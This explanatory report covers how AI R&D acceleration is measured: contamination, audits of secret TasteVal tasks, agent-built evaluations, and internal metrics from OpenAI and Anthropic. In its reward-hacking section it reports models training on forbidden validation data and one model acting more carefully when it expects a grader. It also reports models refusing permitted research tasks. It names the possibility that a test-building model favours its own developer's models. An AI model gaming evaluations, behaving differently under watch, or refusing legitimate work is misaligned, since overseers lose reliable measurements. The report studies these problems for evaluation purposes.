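A task is contaminated if its solution was in the model's training data or is available online during the test. Evaluators can prevent this in several ways.

| Method | How long it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tasks | Until someone leaks them | Outsiders cannot check the tasks |
| Papers newer than the model | Until developers train on newer data | New papers, and new runs of older models for comparison |
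| Tasks written from scratch | Until tasks or solutions become public | About 30 hours of work per task in TasteVal, plus a human baseline |

A task based on a recent paper comes with a strong human result at no extra cost, but its answer is public from the start, as with SDPO in InnovationEval. A task written from scratch has no published answer, but a solution to a similar problem might still work, so Jaffe and Sherburn accepted only tasks where copying such a solution would not earn a high score. Keeping these tasks secret makes them useful for longer.

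Even secret tasks pass through the computers of the company running the model. For its private tasks, METR uses only providers of open models that agree not to retain any data. Secrecy also cannot stop developers from preparing for the kind of tasks a test contains. *How to game the METR plot* points out that they are actively trying to improve on the kind of tasks METR measures. Their models do get better at those tasks, but the scores then overstate how good the models are at other work.

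### Auditing tasks that outsiders cannot see

Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed each TasteVal task three times. They checked the written specification against their criteria, then looked through trial runs by agents for wrong scores and broken rules. Finally, a person tried to cheat the scoring program and then to solve the task honestly. Jaffe and Sherburn revised or discarded tasks that failed a review. But they wrote all the tasks themselves, and readers cannot tell whether the one published example is typical.

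An outside auditor could read the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work with other confidential evidence. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A benchmark auditor could similarly publish a verdict on each task's realism and scoring without describing the task.

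With only eight tasks, the auditor should read them all. If two are flawed, a random sample of three misses both 36% of the time. At ten hours per task and $119 an hour, a full audit would cost $9,520. Rerunning Opus 5.5 once on each task would add $2,256. Together, the audit and reruns would cost less than 5% of the TasteVal bill for one model.

Builders can also publish a cryptographic hash of the task files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. When they retire a task and release it, anyone can use the hash to check that it is the same task the models attempted. Replacing two TasteVal tasks a year would cost about $62,000, mostly to pay experts.

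### Checking for reward hacking

After each run, TasteVal's AI auditor, based on Opus 5.5, examines the task, transcripts and logs, and has up to 100 turns to classify every submission. Jaffe and Sherburn discard the submissions they confirm by hand to be violations. The run's score comes from the remaining submission that did best on the validation data. If none remain, the run gets the naive baseline's score.

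Training on the validation set, which every task forbids, accounted for 33% of invalid submissions. Reward hacking affected 10% of runs by Kimi K2.5 and 8% of runs by GPT-5.4 and o3. The auditor flagged no official submissions from Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.0 at its highest reasoning setting. Jaffe and Sherburn believe the low rates are partly due to careful instructions and task design.

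A single model's clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If Opus 5.5 had a 7% chance of reward hacking in each run, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 42 clean runs in a row. The auditor is also the same model as one of those it audits, so it may overlook the same things. People check only the submissions it flags, so they can correct false alarms but don't learn how much reward hacking it misses.

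Reading a random sample of the other runs would show this. At two hours per run, reading 48 of TasteVal's roughly 960 runs would cost about $11,400, and reading all of them about $228,000, slightly more than the human baseline. Checking also takes time. METR searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people review each one. Its roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but with restarts, repairs and checks, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

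An audit for broken rules can also miss results that are misleading but break no rules, such as the scores inflated by repeated runs in InnovationEval. A model may also behave better because it expects to be checked. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 16 runs by Fable 5.1 and found that it mentioned a grader or verifier in about half of them, and that it often chose a stricter reading of the rules to avoid disqualification. They found no mention of a grader or verifier in 16 runs by GPT-6 Astra.

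### Refusals and missing scores

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks, and Fable 5.0 was excluded because it refused most of them. Jaffe and Sherburn treat refusals as missing data. If they had instead counted the refused task as a very poor result, with a multiplier of 0.05x, Opus 5.5's overall multiplier would have fallen from 2.3x to about 1.4x.

Treating refusals as missing data is better for measuring what a model can do, since a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. A company choosing a model for its own research might prefer to count refusals as failures. The missing results are a bigger problem if the strongest models refuse most often, because those models matter most for a safety threshold. Evaluators can ask developers for versions that refuse less, but then they depend on the developers for access.

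### Agents that build evaluations

Replacing old tests would be cheaper if agents could build new ones. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on this task. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own model usage and $100 for trial tests. It had to produce at least 100 questions on coding, reasoning and office work, with a way to grade the answers and a weight for each question. The researchers then ran the finished tests on 13 models and compared the results with 14 established benchmarks. The agents had seen reference scores from only six of these benchmarks.

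One measure is the share of pairs of models that a test puts in the same order as the benchmarks. The other, called Score, also depends on whether the values themselves agree:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x,y)}{\text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(y) + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $x$ is a model's result on the new test and $y$ is its result on an established benchmark. Suppose three models get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the new test and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on the benchmark. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but the Score is only about 8 because each model's result is 0.4 lower on the new test.

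As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues chose 16 public sources and how many questions to take from each, then had a program draw 120 questions at random. The table uses the 12 models that completed this baseline. It omits the test built by Claude Fable 5, which ran out of money before it finished evaluating the models.

| Builder of the test | Pairs in the right order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 76.1% | 22.2 |
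| Kimi K3 | 74.2% | 17.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.1% | 21.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.5% | 20.5 |
| Random public questions | 68.3% | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.0% | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.8% | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.5% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% | 17.1 |

Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly, and no test could exceed about 91% because the established benchmarks disagree with each other. Seven of the eight agents beat the random questions on Score, but only four beat them on ordering, and two of those four did so by less than a percentage point. Each agent built only one test, so a second attempt might change the ranking.

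Grok's test was also the cheapest to run, at $8.63 for all 13 models. Fable 5.1's cost $109, although both had about 110 questions. Grok wrote short questions that a program could grade, while Fable 5.1 included long professional tasks, which added the cost of using a model to grade them.

The agents fixed some mistakes during their trials. Astra, for example, found that one grading scheme required a statistic that the question did not request. Other flaws remained, including a DeepSeek question that asked for a letter count but already contained the answer. Almost half of the responses to Astra's spreadsheet tasks reached the length limit without a final answer. Grok gave six of its 20 office-work questions 94% of the weight in that area. When Zhang and colleagues weighted all of Grok's questions equally, its overall Score rose from 22.2 to 37.0, but its ordering barely changed.

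Imitating known benchmarks is also easier than deciding what a new one should measure. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

These results are a reason not to let a model build the test for its successors without supervision. The model might also favour other models from its own developer, a possibility *EvalResearchBench* does not test. Using another company's model to build the test would reduce that risk, and a person should read the questions. Reading Grok's 107 questions at ten minutes each would cost about $2,100, which is ten times the budget for building the test but much less than a single expert run in TasteVal.

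Careful reading is not enough to measure a model that is better than the builder. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all scored 100% on Grok's office-work questions, so a stronger model could not score higher. An agent building a benchmark would do better to create tasks like TasteVal's, where the score comes from measuring a trained model and the builder does not need to know the best solution. People would still have to judge whether the measurement represents useful research.

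## Checking benchmarks against what happens inside AI companies

A model that scores highly on even a well-built benchmark may not produce useful research. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can rerun the code behind published papers, models went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks like this cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. An alternative to artificial tasks is to record how researchers already use AI in their work.

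Real work at an AI company already includes the old code, unclear goals and colleagues that a simulated environment has to imitate at great expense. Studying it also doesn't require anyone to build tasks or recruit experts for a separate experiment. However, the company decides what to record, what counts as success and what to publish.

### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users.

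An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), describes how the company measured agents' success up to July. An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long each task would take a person and looked for evidence of the outcome. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which can change the result a lot. If agents clearly succeed at 46 tasks and clearly fail at 54, with another 50 unknown, the reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

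The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. It can rise without any change in the agents if researchers learn what agents are good at, or stay flat while the agents improve if researchers start to trust them with harder work. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report also needed at least one human intervention.

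Other figures in that report measure use more than success. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, but that total includes any time an agent spends repeating a failing command. OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by Epoch AI's six categories of research work. The amount of text in all six had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, though, because a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment can take thousands of lines.

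Some of the best evidence comes from office hours and doesn't depend on a classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers presumably would have kept coming if the agents' help had been useless.

### Anthropic's estimate of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

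This figure depends on how one counts work. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks and people led 74 four-hour tasks, Claude's share would be 26% by number but only 8% by time. The rating models may also rate other versions of Claude too highly. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample without seeing the models' ratings. For 200 items, the standard error would be about three percentage points.

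Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment on difficult moments from real research sessions, when a researcher had to decide what to do next. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article describes the test as whether Claude could pick a better step than the researcher, but the score as how often Claude matched the researcher's judgment. A score of 64% could therefore mean either that Claude usually picked a better step or that it disagreed with the researcher about a third of the time.

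The amount of code is easier to count but harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A July note published by METR (2026) estimates what this implies for a researcher's total output. In a common economic model, output is proportional to

$$\text{code}^{\beta} \times \text{other work}^{1-\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8 times the output. The note's author, Kwa, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, but adds that others at METR disagree.

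The conclusion assumes that a line of code is as useful as before. A reply to the note suggests that easier coding lets people try more ideas without finding good ones any more often. If every project instead needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each took half the time, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that most of the extra code had little value.

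### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had more access to Anthropic's internal data than outside evaluators usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power, benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

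METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
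| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors were more important in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported early signs that it soon might.

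Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted material, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reports that the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other research. METR took no payment but received free model usage. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

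The public estimate comes from an index of benchmarks, so it is not independent evidence that benchmarks predict real research. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The interviews and redacted data could provide a more independent check, but outsiders would have to trust METR's account of them.

### How Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the speed of AI progress, either observed or expected. The baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

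In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

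In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

### Fourteen measures that companies could report

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Some track how much research AI does, and others track whether people can still oversee it.

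| Metric | What a company records | Ease of collection |
|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | AI's scores on research tasks | High |
| Controlled comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | AI's tendency towards sabotage, reward hacking and similar behaviour | High |
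| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high |
| Staff surveys | Reported AI use and productivity gains | High |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate |
| Researchers' time | Time spent on each activity, logged by software | Moderate |
| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI output with defects, by level of review | Low to moderate |
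| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Low to moderate |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high |
| Use of compute | Division of compute among research activities | Relatively straightforward |
| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Relatively straightforward |
| Permission lists | Actions AI may take without human approval | Among the easiest for oversight |

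Surveys, headcount and capital share probably take the least effort to collect, because companies already survey staff and keep personnel and spending records. They are also easy to misread. A company may hire more researchers because AI has made each of them more valuable, and its capital share can rise because it bought more GPUs for reasons unrelated to automation.

Surveys depend on people's ability to judge their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. In another survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, because AI can help people finish many extra tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

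Logged time and defect rates take more work to collect but reveal more about research. If researchers spend less time writing code and more time reviewing it, and defects in AI-written code also fall, automation has probably increased in a useful way. If defects rise instead, the company may be producing more work than it can check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends reading the metrics together for this reason.

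*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that the metrics have no threshold at which a company should act. If capital share rises from 60% to 80%, for example, a company can't tell from that alone whether to slow down. Deciding the response in advance would also make it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

### Comparing benchmark scores with real use

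METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. OpenAI's figures suggest a much shorter horizon in real use. If a typical task in the two-to-four-hour group takes 2.8 hours and METR's curve has a slope of 1, a success rate of 46% corresponds to a 50% horizon of

$$h = 2.8 \times \frac{0.46}{1-0.46} \approx 2.4 \text{ hours}$$

The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. The horizon doubled every 4.6 months, close to the roughly four months that METR finds on its own tasks. With a shallower slope of 0.6, the doubling time would be 2.8 months, so the match may be partly luck. The models also come from different companies, and the mix of delegated tasks may have changed. Still, the comparison suggests that a benchmark can track the pace of improvement fairly well while greatly overestimating the length of tasks that agents can handle in practice.

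GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on OpenAI's debugging test, which is also higher than the figure from real use. But each bug in the test had a known solution and a clear sign of success, which many delegated tasks lack.

The gap is wider for code that makes models run faster. Two models beat every human expert at speeding up RE-Bench's GPU program in 2024, yet two years later OpenAI's agents succeeded at only a quarter of tasks on the code that serves models to users. Agents that can speed up one short program may still struggle to change a large system that has to keep working for millions of people. Researchers may also solve the quick serving problems themselves and give agents only the rest.

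TasteVal and METR's measurements at Anthropic agree better on when progress recently sped up. TasteVal's faster trend began around December 2025, close to the start of the acceleration METR measured.

### Fast progress despite failures on open-ended projects

Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Suppose better software normally provides a share $s$ of progress and growth in training compute provides the rest. If progress doubles while compute grows as before, software has to improve faster by a factor of

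$$1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

This is 3 if $s$ is one half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Better software requires both researchers' work and GPU time for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. New improvements also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, though METR's criticism of such surveys applies here too.

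A tenfold speed-up can be consistent with the shadow evaluations, in which agents failed to turn a research question into a good paper, mainly because people inside the companies choose the question and step in when an agent goes wrong. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Alone, it completes the project correctly only 12% of the time. If a researcher catches and fixes four of every five mistakes, the success rate rises to 67%. The agent may save the researcher weeks of work even though it would usually fail by itself.

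Companies can also benefit from agents that rarely have a new idea. Much of a company's progress comes from testing many known ideas, fixing broken experiments and keeping training runs running properly, and OpenAI's agents are good at that last job. A company can use a single successful change in every later model, and it loses only time and compute on the failed attempts. An agent that has to write one convincing paper can't discard its failures as easily.

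METR's estimate of acceleration also favours what agents do well, because it covers progress on well-specified tasks and would miss a lack of progress on open-ended research. People may come to limit progress as agents take over more of the other work, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Testing whether a benchmark predicts research value

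A company could compare models' benchmark scores with their success rates in its own research, but a reliable comparison would need many models. With five models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99, so there may be no relationship. With 20 models, the interval is about 0.55 to 0.92.

Benchmark scores could correlate strongly with research success even if the benchmark doesn't measure research skill, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. A test of chess puzzles might predict research success nearly as well as a test of research. A better check is whether the benchmark predicts which of two models released at about the same time will be better at research, or which kinds of work each will do best. For example, a model that leads on a benchmark of GPU programs but not in general ability should also do better on code for serving models.

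The most convincing evidence would come from assigning real tasks to models at random. Detecting an increase in the success rate from 46% to 56% takes about 390 tasks per model, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Researchers already delegate tasks every day, so the main extra work is judging the results. People should do this without knowing which model did each task.

Trials that compare AI with no AI are harder to run. In early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI. A later repeat gave some evidence of a speed-up, but METR (2026) considers it very weak because cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably changed who took part. Working times were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Comparing two models avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to work without AI and the trial can measure success instead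 of time.

An AI can succeed at a task that wasn't worth doing, so a company could check after three months whether the code was still in use, whether a finding had survived a repeat experiment and whether the idea had entered a major training run. If higher benchmark scores predict both immediate success and these later outcomes, they are much stronger evidence of research value than if they predict immediate success alone. Few projects reach a major training run, so that measure would need the largest sample.

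Outsiders can do a smaller version of this with public data. In April 2026, METR classified the contributions of people and agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each new record is a real improvement that others can reproduce, and the contest's history shows who contributed what. The contest is therefore an inexpensive way to check benchmarks of training speed, though everyone works on the same small model towards the same goal.
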